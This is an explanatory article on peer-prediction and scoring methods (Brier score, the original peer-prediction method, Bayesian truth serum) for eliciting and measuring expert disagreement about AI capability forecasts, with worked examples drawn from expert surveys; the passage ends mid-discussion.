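# Peer prediction for eliciting expert disagreement about AI capabilities

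## Why forecasts of AI capabilities are hard to score

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check the answers against the facts. Whoever runs the survey pays each respondent based on how their answers compare with other respondents' answers, using a rule under which honesty pays best, given certain assumptions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms and lists long-term forecasting, risk estimates and data labelling among their proposed uses. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are an obvious candidate, since many resolve late, ambiguously or never.

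Suppose a survey team asks 100 AI experts whether, by the end of 2030, a commercial AI model will outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation. The question concerns a capability threshold, a stated level of performance that a model either has or has not reached by a given date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a longer-dated version to the panelists in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies that the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If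 they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

No existing test settles that question. Someone would have to choose the occupations, find the 90th-percentile workers, draw up the tasks and judge the results.

The same survey included a question that is much easier to score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Panelists forecast the longest task length at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's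 Mythos model, so anyone could see from METR's chart that the public's median was already too low.

Benchmark questions may not stay easy to resolve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update includes tasks on which success is a matter of judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. Benchmark questions resolve automatically mostly when a program can check the work, and a threshold that covers every non-physical occupation includes much work that no program can check.

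### Scoring against an outcome

When the outcome of a forecast becomes known, a proper scoring rule is a good way to score it. Such a rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) recounts how meteorologists devised these rules to assess weather forecasts and economists adopted them to elicit beliefs. Many authors call a rule "strictly proper" only if the honest report is the only best one. The strict sense matters here because a rule that pays everyone nothing is also proper in the looser sense.

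The best-known example is the Brier score. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, and let p be the stated probability. The forecaster's penalty is (p − y)². A forecaster who believes the probability is q, and who states p, expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting zero. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) writes the same rule as a reward, 1 − (p − y)².

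A scoring rule can seem fair and still reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the subject with a rule that pays experts the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 from reporting 20% and 0.80 from reporting 0%. Forecasters do best to report 0% if their true estimate is below 50% and 100% if it is above. The survey team therefore loses the probabilities it wanted to collect, yet *Forecasting* (2020) lists the rule among the improper rules still in common use.

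Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other forecasters do. Lehmann therefore advises against peer-based payments wherever the truth is available.

### When the outcome is late or disputed

In theory, experts still have an incentive to report honestly when their forecasts are unlikely to be checked. If the survey team will resolve only one question in ten, chosen at random, every expected penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the honest report is still the best one. This no longer holds when the chance that a question is resolved depends on its answer.

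Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show how easily this happens with events that have no fixed date. A "yes" resolves on the day the event occurs, but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards therefore gives extra weight to the cases in which the event comes early. Take an expert who sees a 20% chance that a model crosses the threshold in the first half of the period and a 10% chance that it does so in the second, and who values a payment at the halfway mark 1.5 times as much as one at the end. Her honest answer is 30%. Their formula gives her best report under the Brier score as

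(0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.36.

Questions that ask for a date have the same defect, and it becomes large over long horizons. Suppose an expert thinks a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment in the next 20 years and discounts the future at 5% a year. She believes there is a 50% chance of it within ten years, but her best report under the standard extension of the Brier score to dates is 62%.

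To see whether real forecasters behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of question on the forecasting platform Metaculus: 775 with a fixed resolution date and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among the 202 forecasters who met their criteria, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time when the date was fixed and 17.1% when it was open. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared forecasters only with themselves. Nobody can observe what the forecasters believed, though, and an honest tendency to expect change too soon would produce much the same gap. Only about 3% of the open-dated predictions concerned AI.

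In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded AI forecasts against 18 months of results and found that most, including his own, underestimated progress. He had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% a year ahead of that date and 94% by September 2026. If impatience leads AI forecasters to expect progress too soon, other errors have recently outweighed it.

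A disputed outcome can cause the same problem as a delayed one. If a spectacular demonstration gets a quick "yes" while the absence of one leaves the question open for years, the two answers again carry different weights. Some questions that seem clear-cut are also slow to resolve. One example is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each have a large cash prize. In September 2026 an AI model seems to have solved one, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

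The wording of a question can also make forecasts hard to score. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports the researchers' view that the cause of the 56-year gap is unclear and that differences in definition and framing may contribute. Two experts who disagree about "AI that matches professionals" may have different thresholds in mind, and scoring their forecasts would not show this.

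When outcomes don't arrive, the survey team also loses the feedback that helps forecasters improve and shows others whom to trust. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) asked a group of forecasters to rate research questions, and they rated the effectiveness of long-term AI forecasting as highly important but the least feasible question on the list. Grading experts on short-term benchmark questions to judge their reliability on distant ones provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because benchmark results tend to move together. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises the possibility that recent underestimates are one large correlated failure, in which case a dozen missed benchmarks would provide little more evidence about an expert than one.

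Waiting for the outcome doesn't help with some questions. For example, an expert who forecasts a global catastrophe has little reason to care about a payment due after it.

### The outcome, the belief and the belief about others

A question like the one put to the 100 experts involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the outcome, which is whether a model will reach the threshold by the end of 2030. The second is each expert's belief about the outcome, which she gives as her own report in the form of a yes or no, a probability or a date. The third is what she thinks the other experts believe, which she gives as a predicted report. This may be a share ("40 of the 100 will say yes"), a median or a whole distribution. An expert can give a probability of 20%, expect the median colleague to say 40%, and be wrong on both counts.

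The spread, meaning how far the experts' reports differ from one another, is distinct from each expert's own uncertainty. If all 100 experts say 50%, there is no spread, but each expert is very uncertain. If half say 5% and half say 95%, the average is still 50%, but everyone is confident and the panel is split.

These quantities can be checked at very different times. The threshold question may stay open for decades, but the survey team can score a predicted report with an ordinary proper scoring rule on the day the survey closes, because it already has the other experts' own reports. An expert's own report is harder to score because there is no outcome available to compare it with. Peer prediction tries to compensate by using the link between what an expert believes and what she expects her colleagues to report.

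### A model with two states

A small model shows where that link comes from. Suppose the evidence for the capability is either strong or weak, and every expert considers the two equally likely before looking into the matter. This shared starting belief is called the common prior. Each expert then receives a signal, which is the private evidence or impression on which she bases her opinion, perhaps from her own experiments or from a month of working with the latest models. The signal is favourable 70% of the time if the evidence is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak.

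An expert with a favourable signal updates by Bayes' rule. Her probability for the strong state becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

Next she considers a colleague. If the state is strong, the colleague has a favourable signal with probability 0.7, and if it is weak, with probability 0.3. She therefore expects a share of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of her colleagues to have favourable signals. An expert with an unfavourable signal gives the strong state only 30% and expects 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

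| Expert's signal | Probability she gives the strong state | Share of colleagues she expects to have a favourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Favourable | 70% | 58% |
| Unfavourable | 30% | 42% |

The calculation relies on conditional independence, the assumption that once the true state is fixed, one expert's signal gives no further information about another's. She needs this assumption to use 0.7 and 0.3 for her colleague without adjusting them for her own signal. If all 100 experts had formed their impression from the same leaked demonstration, she could infer from a favourable signal that everyone else had one too, and the 58% would be 100%. Experts' signals are still correlated under conditional independence. Two experts in the model agree 58% of the time because both signals depend on the same underlying state.

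Peer prediction uses the gap between 58% and 42%. In the original method, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005, the organiser asks each expert only for her signal. The organiser then converts her answer into a forecast of the chance that a randomly chosen colleague will answer "favourable" (58% if she answered "favourable", 42% if she answered "unfavourable"), and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the colleague's answer as the outcome. Under the Brier score, an expert with a favourable signal expects a penalty of 0.2436 if she reports it truthfully and 0.2692 if she lies, as long as her colleagues are honest.

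Paying experts for agreeing with one another would not ensure honest reports. If experts share a prior that gives strong evidence only a 20% chance and weak evidence the rest, an expert with a favourable signal expects about 45% of her colleagues to share it. A payment for matching would therefore push her to report "unfavourable" along with the probable majority. Peer prediction still rewards her for honesty, because her forecast differs from that of an expert with an unfavourable signal, who would expect only 34% of colleagues to have a favourable one.

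However, the condition that colleagues are honest matters a great deal. If all 100 experts agree to answer "favourable" whatever they think, each gets a penalty of 0.42² = 0.1764 in the evenly balanced model, well below the penalty for honesty. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simplified version of the game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better, while a comparison group on a flat fee was more truthful. The design made collusion unusually easy by displaying the possible earnings, and telling the truth took no effort, so the result may not apply to experts who each answer a hard question once.

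The organiser must also know the common prior to compute the 58% and the 42%. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this requirement as one of the original method's two main limitations, along with the untruthful equilibria. Nobody knows such a prior for AI capabilities, and Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents' priors often differ widely. The organiser can avoid having to know the prior by also asking every expert to predict the others' reports, so that the experts supply the two percentages themselves. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) treats this pairing of report and prediction as the standard framework. For example, a reviewer might recommend accepting a paper and predict that 40% of reviewers will do the same. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed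 in 2004, uses the same two questions.

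## Measuring the spread of opinion and experts' predictions of it

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to ask each expert for a report and compare the answers. If the experts give single numbers, the survey team can look at how widely the numbers range. If they give probability distributions, the team can compare both the value each expert expects and how certain each one is. A pooled forecast mixes these differences together, but a short calculation can separate them.

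### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

Suppose 100 experts forecast the score the best AI model will get on some benchmark in 2030. Each gives a probability for every possible score, and the team pools the forecasts by averaging the probabilities. Drawing a score from the pooled forecast is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing a score from her forecast.

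Write μᵢ for the average score that expert i expects, σᵢ² for the variance of her forecast, and μ̄ for the average of μᵢ across the panel. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory,

variance of the pooled forecast = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The average of σᵢ² is the within-expert uncertainty, or how unsure the experts are individually. The average of (μᵢ − μ̄)² is the between-expert disagreement, which is zero when all the experts expect the same average score, however unsure each of them is.

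Very different panels can produce the same pooled forecast. In one panel, every expert thinks that scores of 20, 30, 70 and 80 are equally likely. In another, half the experts give 20 and 30 a 50% chance each, and the other half give 70 and 80 a 50% chance each. Both pooled forecasts give each score a 25% chance, with an average of 50 and a variance of (30² + 20² + 20² + 30²)/4 = 650.

| | Everyone equally unsure | Two confident camps |
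|---|---|---|
| Within-expert uncertainty | 650 | 25 |
| Between-expert disagreement | 0 | 625 |
| Variance of the pooled forecast | 650 | 650 |

In the divided panel, each expert's forecast has a variance of only 25, because her two scores lie 5 points either side of her average. The camps' averages are 25 and 75, each 25 points from the middle, so the disagreement is 25² = 625, or 96% of the total variance. Someone who saw only the pooled forecast could not tell the panels apart, but the difference matters to anyone acting on it. If everyone is unsure, more evidence would help the whole panel, whereas if the panel has two confident camps, half the experts are badly wrong and it would be useful to know what divides them.

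The same calculation works for yes-or-no questions. If an expert gives an event probability p, the variance of that forecast is p(1 − p). In the earlier example, the panel that unanimously says 50% has a within-expert uncertainty of 0.25 and no disagreement. The panel split between 5% and 95% has a within-expert uncertainty of 0.0475 and a disagreement of 0.2025.

However, the disagreement figure does not show how opinions are distributed. A panel whose average forecasts ranged evenly from about 7 to 93 would also have a disagreement of about 625, but it would have no camps. A survey team that wants to know whether experts have split into camps still has to plot their answers.

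### How much AI experts disagree

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, applied this calculation to the first three surveys of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. At least one of these surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

The team wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew up lists of highly cited researchers, people who had written top-rated papers at machine-learning conferences, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and research staff at think tanks. It also invited people TIME magazine had named among the most influential in AI. It asked invitees to recommend others, including two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

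Of the 4,013 people on the full lists for the four professions, 280, or 7%, completed a survey. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of the first survey's respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the main results barely changed. But reweighting cannot correct for differences of opinion between people in the same group who responded and those who didn't. If the lab employees who ignored the invitation expect much faster progress than those who accepted it, the panel understates the disagreement among experts.

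For quantities such as a benchmark score or a share of sales, each expert typically gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true value will be lower than 9%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers, pooled the curves and split the variance into within-expert uncertainty and between-expert disagreement. Across questions of this type, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. The split was nearly even, so the experts' central forecasts differed from one another about as much as a typical expert thought her own forecast might be off.

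In one question, experts forecast the share of working hours in the United States that people would spend with help from generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave central forecasts of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts' uncertainty was about as wide as this spread. The median expert gave a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%. Uncertainty within experts' own forecasts accounted for 53% of the pooled variance, and differences between experts accounted for the other 47%.

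Experts can disagree more about the same question when the forecast date is further away. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to within-expert uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Those figures imply that the standard deviation of the experts' central forecasts rose from about 3.4 points to about 15. Their individual uncertainty grew more slowly, from about 4.6 points to about 16.

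This is not a general rule. On a question about the share of new-drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement made up 59% of the variance for 2027 and 2030 but 52% for 2040. Experts still differed very widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a central forecast of 10% or less and a quarter giving 50% or more.

Most of this disagreement is among experts who do similar work. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four professional groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

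### Disagreement about a Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. For this question, experts gave a probability instead of percentiles. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. For 2030, the median was 20%, with quartiles of 10% and 50%. When the experts answered in 2025, only one of the seven problems had been solved.

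Even with quartiles as far apart as 30% and 81%, much of the variance comes from individual uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues do not report how the variance divides for this question, but the quartiles allow a rough estimate. If the answers were spread evenly within each quarter of the panel, the average probability would be about 55% and the total variance about 0.247. Disagreement would contribute about 0.085, roughly a third of the total. An event either happens or it doesn't, so even an expert who gives it 81% is still quite uncertain. The disagreement share on a yes-or-no question is therefore not directly comparable with the 51% for quantities.

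### What can distort the split

The 51% also depends on assumptions about the tails of each expert's forecast, because three percentiles describe only the middle half of her distribution and the variance depends heavily on the rest. Suppose an expert's 25th and 75th percentiles lie 10 points either side of her median. If her distribution is a bell curve, its variance is about 220. If it is flat, with no tails, the variance is about 133. In a panel of such experts with a disagreement of 220, disagreement would account for 50% of the total under the bell curve and 62% under the flat distribution. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less reliable in the tails, and they report the raw quartiles, which need no such assumption.

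Some disagreement may come from experts reading the question differently. The team dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways. Smaller misunderstandings could go undetected and add to the apparent disagreement on other questions.

Incentives can also widen the range of answers. LEAP pays experts a flat fee of about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for top performers can encourage forecasters to give more extreme answers than they believe. An expert who wants to come first among 339 gains little from a forecast close to everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues do not say how much this affected LEAP, but the flat fee probably limits the temptation.

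The pooled forecast is useful mainly as a description of what the panel thinks, and is not necessarily the best forecast to act on. Even when every expert's forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, the pooled forecast generally is not.

### Economists' forecasts of the effects of AI

Disagreement accounted for a much smaller share of the variance when some of the same researchers surveyed economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for several economic outcomes. The table adds up the variance components that the researchers report for economists.

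| Outcome | Share from disagreement, 2030 | Share from disagreement, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Unemployment rate | 16% | 25% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |

For GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from economists' own uncertainty. The difference from LEAP's even split is probably due more to the questions than to the respondents. Economists have decades of data on GDP growth, but there is no comparable record for sales of AI-discovered drugs. The survey displayed the GDP history prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much, which would have made their forecasts more similar.

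The researchers also wanted to know whether economists disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its economic effects. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030 and asked for the probability of each scenario. Respondents then gave one set of economic forecasts overall and another assuming rapid progress. From these answers, the researchers worked out what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then applied the law of total variance twice, splitting the variance by scenario and then by forecaster.

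Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance in GDP forecasts for 2030, compared with only 0.3% for disagreement arising from differences between scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about how AI would affect the economy, whereas Cunningham (2025) had argued that the dispute is about the future of AI itself.

Economists nevertheless disagree about AI capabilities. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of about 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on the GDP figures because the economists expect similar growth in every scenario. On average they gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and their median forecasts suggest that it would raise growth in 2030 by about one percentage point. The scenario therefore accounts for roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 of the total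 variance of 2.23, and even a large dispute about the 14% would be hard to see in the GDP forecasts. A survey team that wants to measure disagreement about a capability has to ask about it directly.

The conclusion also depends on whether respondents understood the scenarios in the same way. Each scenario combined research, coding, robotics and other abilities, so two economists could both assume "rapid progress" but imagine different capabilities. Some of the 16.1% would then be disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also removed between 11% and 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were mathematically inconsistent.

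### Scoring a prediction of other people's answers

All these figures come from experts' own reports. The survey team can score experts' predictions of each other's reports as soon as the survey closes, but it needs to choose the scoring rule carefully because different rules reward different answers.

Suppose the team asks 100 experts whether AI will reach a capability threshold by 2030, and asks each to predict what percentage of the others will say yes. One expert has heard that a new result may have changed people's minds. She thinks there is a 60% chance that news of it has not spread and 20% of the others will say yes, and a 40% chance that it has spread and 70% will. Her expected share is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40%. Her median is 20%, because she thinks that figure is more likely than not.

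| Her prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 40% | 600 | 24 |
| 70% | 1,500 | 30 |

If the penalty is the squared error, she does best by predicting 40%, even though she is certain the share will not be 40%. If the penalty is the absolute error, she does best by predicting 20%.

If S is the actual share and r is her prediction, the expected squared error is (r − average of S)² plus a variance that her prediction cannot change, as with the Brier score. She therefore minimizes it by predicting the average. With absolute error, raising r by one point adds a point to her error if the share turns out lower and removes a point if it turns out higher. She stops raising r at the median, where the two are equally likely.

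Percentiles other than the median need unequal penalties. To elicit a 25th percentile, the team can deduct 0.75 for each point the prediction is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. LEAP scores its percentile forecasts with this kind of rule and uses squared error for questions that ask for a single number. The survey team should tell experts whether it wants an average or a median and pay them accordingly. Otherwise two experts with identical beliefs may give different predictions, and the team may mistake this for disagreement about the field.

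An expert can also predict the share of yes answers exactly and still misjudge how far apart people are. Suppose the choices are "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", and she predicts that 25% of experts will choose each. If 40% agree, 40% disagree and 10% choose each of the weaker answers, she has correctly predicted that half will be on each side, but she expected mild disagreement and the panel is polarised. The team can detect this by asking her for all four shares, instead of only the total on the yes side, and adding up the squared errors, which come to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. She minimises that penalty in expectation by reporting the share she expects for each answer.

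For numerical reports, the team must decide whether it wants her to predict the panel's spread or a single colleague's answer. An expert might think it equally likely that all her colleagues will give a probability of 30% and that they will all give 80%. She is certain that the spread will be zero, yet she is very unsure what a randomly chosen colleague will say. The law of total variance applies here too:

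variance of a random colleague's answer = variance she expects within the panel + variance of her forecast of the panel's average.

In this example, the variance within the panel is zero, and all 625 comes from her uncertainty about the average. If the team treated her forecast for one colleague as her estimate of the spread, it would conclude that she thinks the field strongly disagrees.

The team should also score each expert's prediction against only the other experts' answers. In a panel of five, an expert could shift the share of yes answers by 20 percentage points just by changing her own answer. With 100 experts the effect is only one point, but it is still easy to remove.

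### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for both their own opinions and their predictions of other people's. The idea came from surveys in which philosophers had reported their own views and predicted those of their profession. The NLP survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its record of opinion is now mainly of historical interest.

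Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The reported results cover only these 327, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Respondents read about 30 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The researchers left out a neutral option to make people consider which way they leaned, but respondents could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. After each set of statements, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree at least weakly, choosing from five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

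One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. A large majority disagreed, but respondents thought the view was much more popular than it was. A large majority also wanted the field to give higher priority to insights from neighbouring sciences such as linguistics and cognitive science, but respondents greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted this.

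Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the largest group chose problem formulation and task design. Respondents had expected more people to choose hardware and data scaling.

Most of these errors were in the same direction, with researchers thinking the field was more committed to scale and benchmarks than their colleagues' own answers suggest. Michael and colleagues argue that such mistakes do practical harm, for instance when a young researcher avoids a topic she thinks is important because she wrongly believes reviewers will dismiss it. They point out that people learn about their field from conversations, invited talks and social media, where prominent and controversial voices reach more people.

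Part of the mismatch could come from who answered the survey. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the field's professional association, while people in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry. If enthusiasts for scaling were less likely to take the survey, an accurate prediction about the field would look wrong when compared with the respondents' views. The researchers also didn't pay for accurate predictions. They gave $10 to charity for each participant, regardless of their answers, and let people skip the prediction questions.

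### Why predictions can be wrong without anyone reasoning badly

People who have no idea what their colleagues think may choose the middle range. Suppose 15% of researchers agree with a statement. If 60% of respondents know that support is low and choose 0–20%, and the other 40% guess 40–60%, the average of the midpoints is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26%. The field seems to overestimate support by 11 points, although nobody holds a definite false belief about it. Guesses like these make support for unpopular views look overestimated and support for popular views look underestimated.

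Well-informed, careful experts can produce the same pattern. In the model with two states from the previous section, experts with a favourable signal expect 58% of colleagues to share it, and those with an unfavourable signal expect 42% of colleagues to have a favourable one. If the evidence is in fact strong, 70% of the experts have favourable signals, and their average prediction is

0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 42 = 53.2%.

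The panel as a whole underestimates the favourable share by almost 17 points, even though every expert has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Each has seen only one signal, so each predicts a share closer to the middle.

Either explanation could account for part of the mismatch on scaling, where few people agreed, and on neighbouring sciences, where many did. Neither works as well for some other statements in the 2022 survey. Respondents split almost evenly on whether solving some important problems would require representations of language based on linguistic theory, and on whether it would require built-in assumptions designed by experts. Guesses near the middle would have been accurate for those statements, but respondents still underestimated support. Their underestimates are better evidence that researchers shared a mistaken impression of their field.

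Unlike own reports, predicted reports show how much disagreement experts think there is and which views they wrongly consider rare or common. But they are a poor substitute for asking experts what they think. In the model, the favourable share is 70% when the evidence is strong and 30% when it is weak, but the average prediction only moves from 53.2% to 46.8%. A survey team with only the predictions would see a panel that looked evenly divided in both cases.

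## Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

In the model with two states, 70% of the experts have favourable signals when the evidence is strong, but the experts' average prediction of that share is only about 53%. The Bayesian truth serum pays experts according to such gaps. It relies on the same principle as the original peer-prediction method, in which the organiser makes the prediction for each expert.

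### When the organiser makes the forecast

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, final version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the original peer prediction method for ratings of products, academic papers and grant proposals. A rater reports a good or bad experience, and the organiser scores the forecast that her report implies about another rater's report.

In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are high quality and give a good experience 85% of the time, while the other half do so 45% of the time. A rater who has a bad experience therefore suspects that the product is poor, but she still expects 54% of other raters to have a good experience. If the organiser paid her for matching another rater, she would do better to say "good". Peer prediction instead treats her answer as a forecast of another rater's answer. "Bad" counts as a forecast of a 54% chance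 that the other rater says "good", and "good" counts as a forecast of a 71% chance. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the other rater's actual answer. She expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

The difference is small, but the organiser can multiply every score by a constant to increase the reward for honesty, and add a fixed sum so that nobody loses money. Neither change affects which report is best. A larger multiplier also gives raters more reason to examine the product carefully, because a rater who has done so can expect a better score than one who guesses.

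The organiser still needs the prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, which is feasible for a website with records on thousands of restaurants. A survey team that asks about AI capabilities has no comparable record.

Raters can also know things about each other that the organiser does not. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. The organiser's forecast doesn't account for that knowledge, so the economist may misreport her own opinion to bring the forecast closer to the reaction she expects. An employee of an AI company would have the same incentive if she doubted that a capability was close but knew that several colleagues on the panel had just seen an impressive demonstration.

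### The truth serum's two scores

Prelec's method gives each expert an information score for her own answer and a prediction score for her estimate of the share of experts who will give each answer.

The information score for answer k is

log(xₖ / ȳₖ),

where xₖ is the share of experts who gave that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. To calculate a geometric mean, the organiser averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back into a share. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the experts collectively predicted, and negative if it is less common.

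The prediction score is

α × the sum over all answers of xₖ log(yₖ / xₖ),

where yₖ is the share that this expert predicted and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. It is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. Since it is a form of the logarithmic score, she does best to state the shares she really expects.

In the two-state model, experts with favourable signals predict that 58% of answers will be "favourable", and the others predict 42%. If the evidence is strong, 70% of the panel predict 58% and 30% predict 42%, which gives a geometric mean of 52.6%. The information score for "favourable" is ln(0.70/0.526) = +0.285.

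| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "favourable" | 70% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the predicted shares | 52.6% | 46.3% |
| Information score for "favourable" | +0.285 | −0.433 |
| Information score for "unfavourable" | −0.433 | +0.285 |

An expert with a favourable signal believes there is a 70% chance that the evidence is strong. If everyone else is honest, her expected information score is

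0.7 × 0.285 + 0.3 × (−0.433) = +0.07 for answering "favourable",

0.7 × (−0.433) + 0.3 × 0.285 = −0.22 for answering "unfavourable".

Her best prediction is 58%, which earns an expected −0.069 before weighting, while 50% would earn −0.082. If α is 1, an honest expert's two scores cancel out on average, and the panel's scores add up to zero whatever anyone reports. The organiser can pay a flat fee on top.

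### Why honest answers pay

An expert with a favourable signal expects 58% of her colleagues to share it. She expects their average prediction to be lower, at 0.58 × 58 + 0.42 × 42 = 51%, because those with unfavourable signals will predict 42%. By the same reasoning, she expects "unfavourable" to be less common than predicted. Each expert therefore thinks her own answer is most likely to exceed its predicted share, even if she knows she is in a minority.

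A short calculation shows that this is more than a rough tendency. In a large panel, the information score for "favourable" when the evidence is strong is an average, taken over colleagues, of

log(share who answer "favourable" / share that the colleague predicted).

For a colleague who also has a favourable signal, the ratio is 0.70/0.58 = 1.21. An observer who knows only that colleague's signal gives strong evidence a probability of 70%. A second favourable signal would raise this to 84.5%, and the ratio 0.845/0.70 is also 1.21. Bayes' rule makes the two ratios equal for every answer, colleague and state.

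The information score therefore measures how much an expert's answer would raise the observer's probability for the true state. The expert wants that probability to be as accurate as possible under the logarithmic score, and she achieves this by telling the observer her real signal. The organiser never has to learn which state is true, because the formula uses only the experts' answers and predictions.

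This argument depends on conditional independence, which fails when experts share evidence, and on several other conditions.

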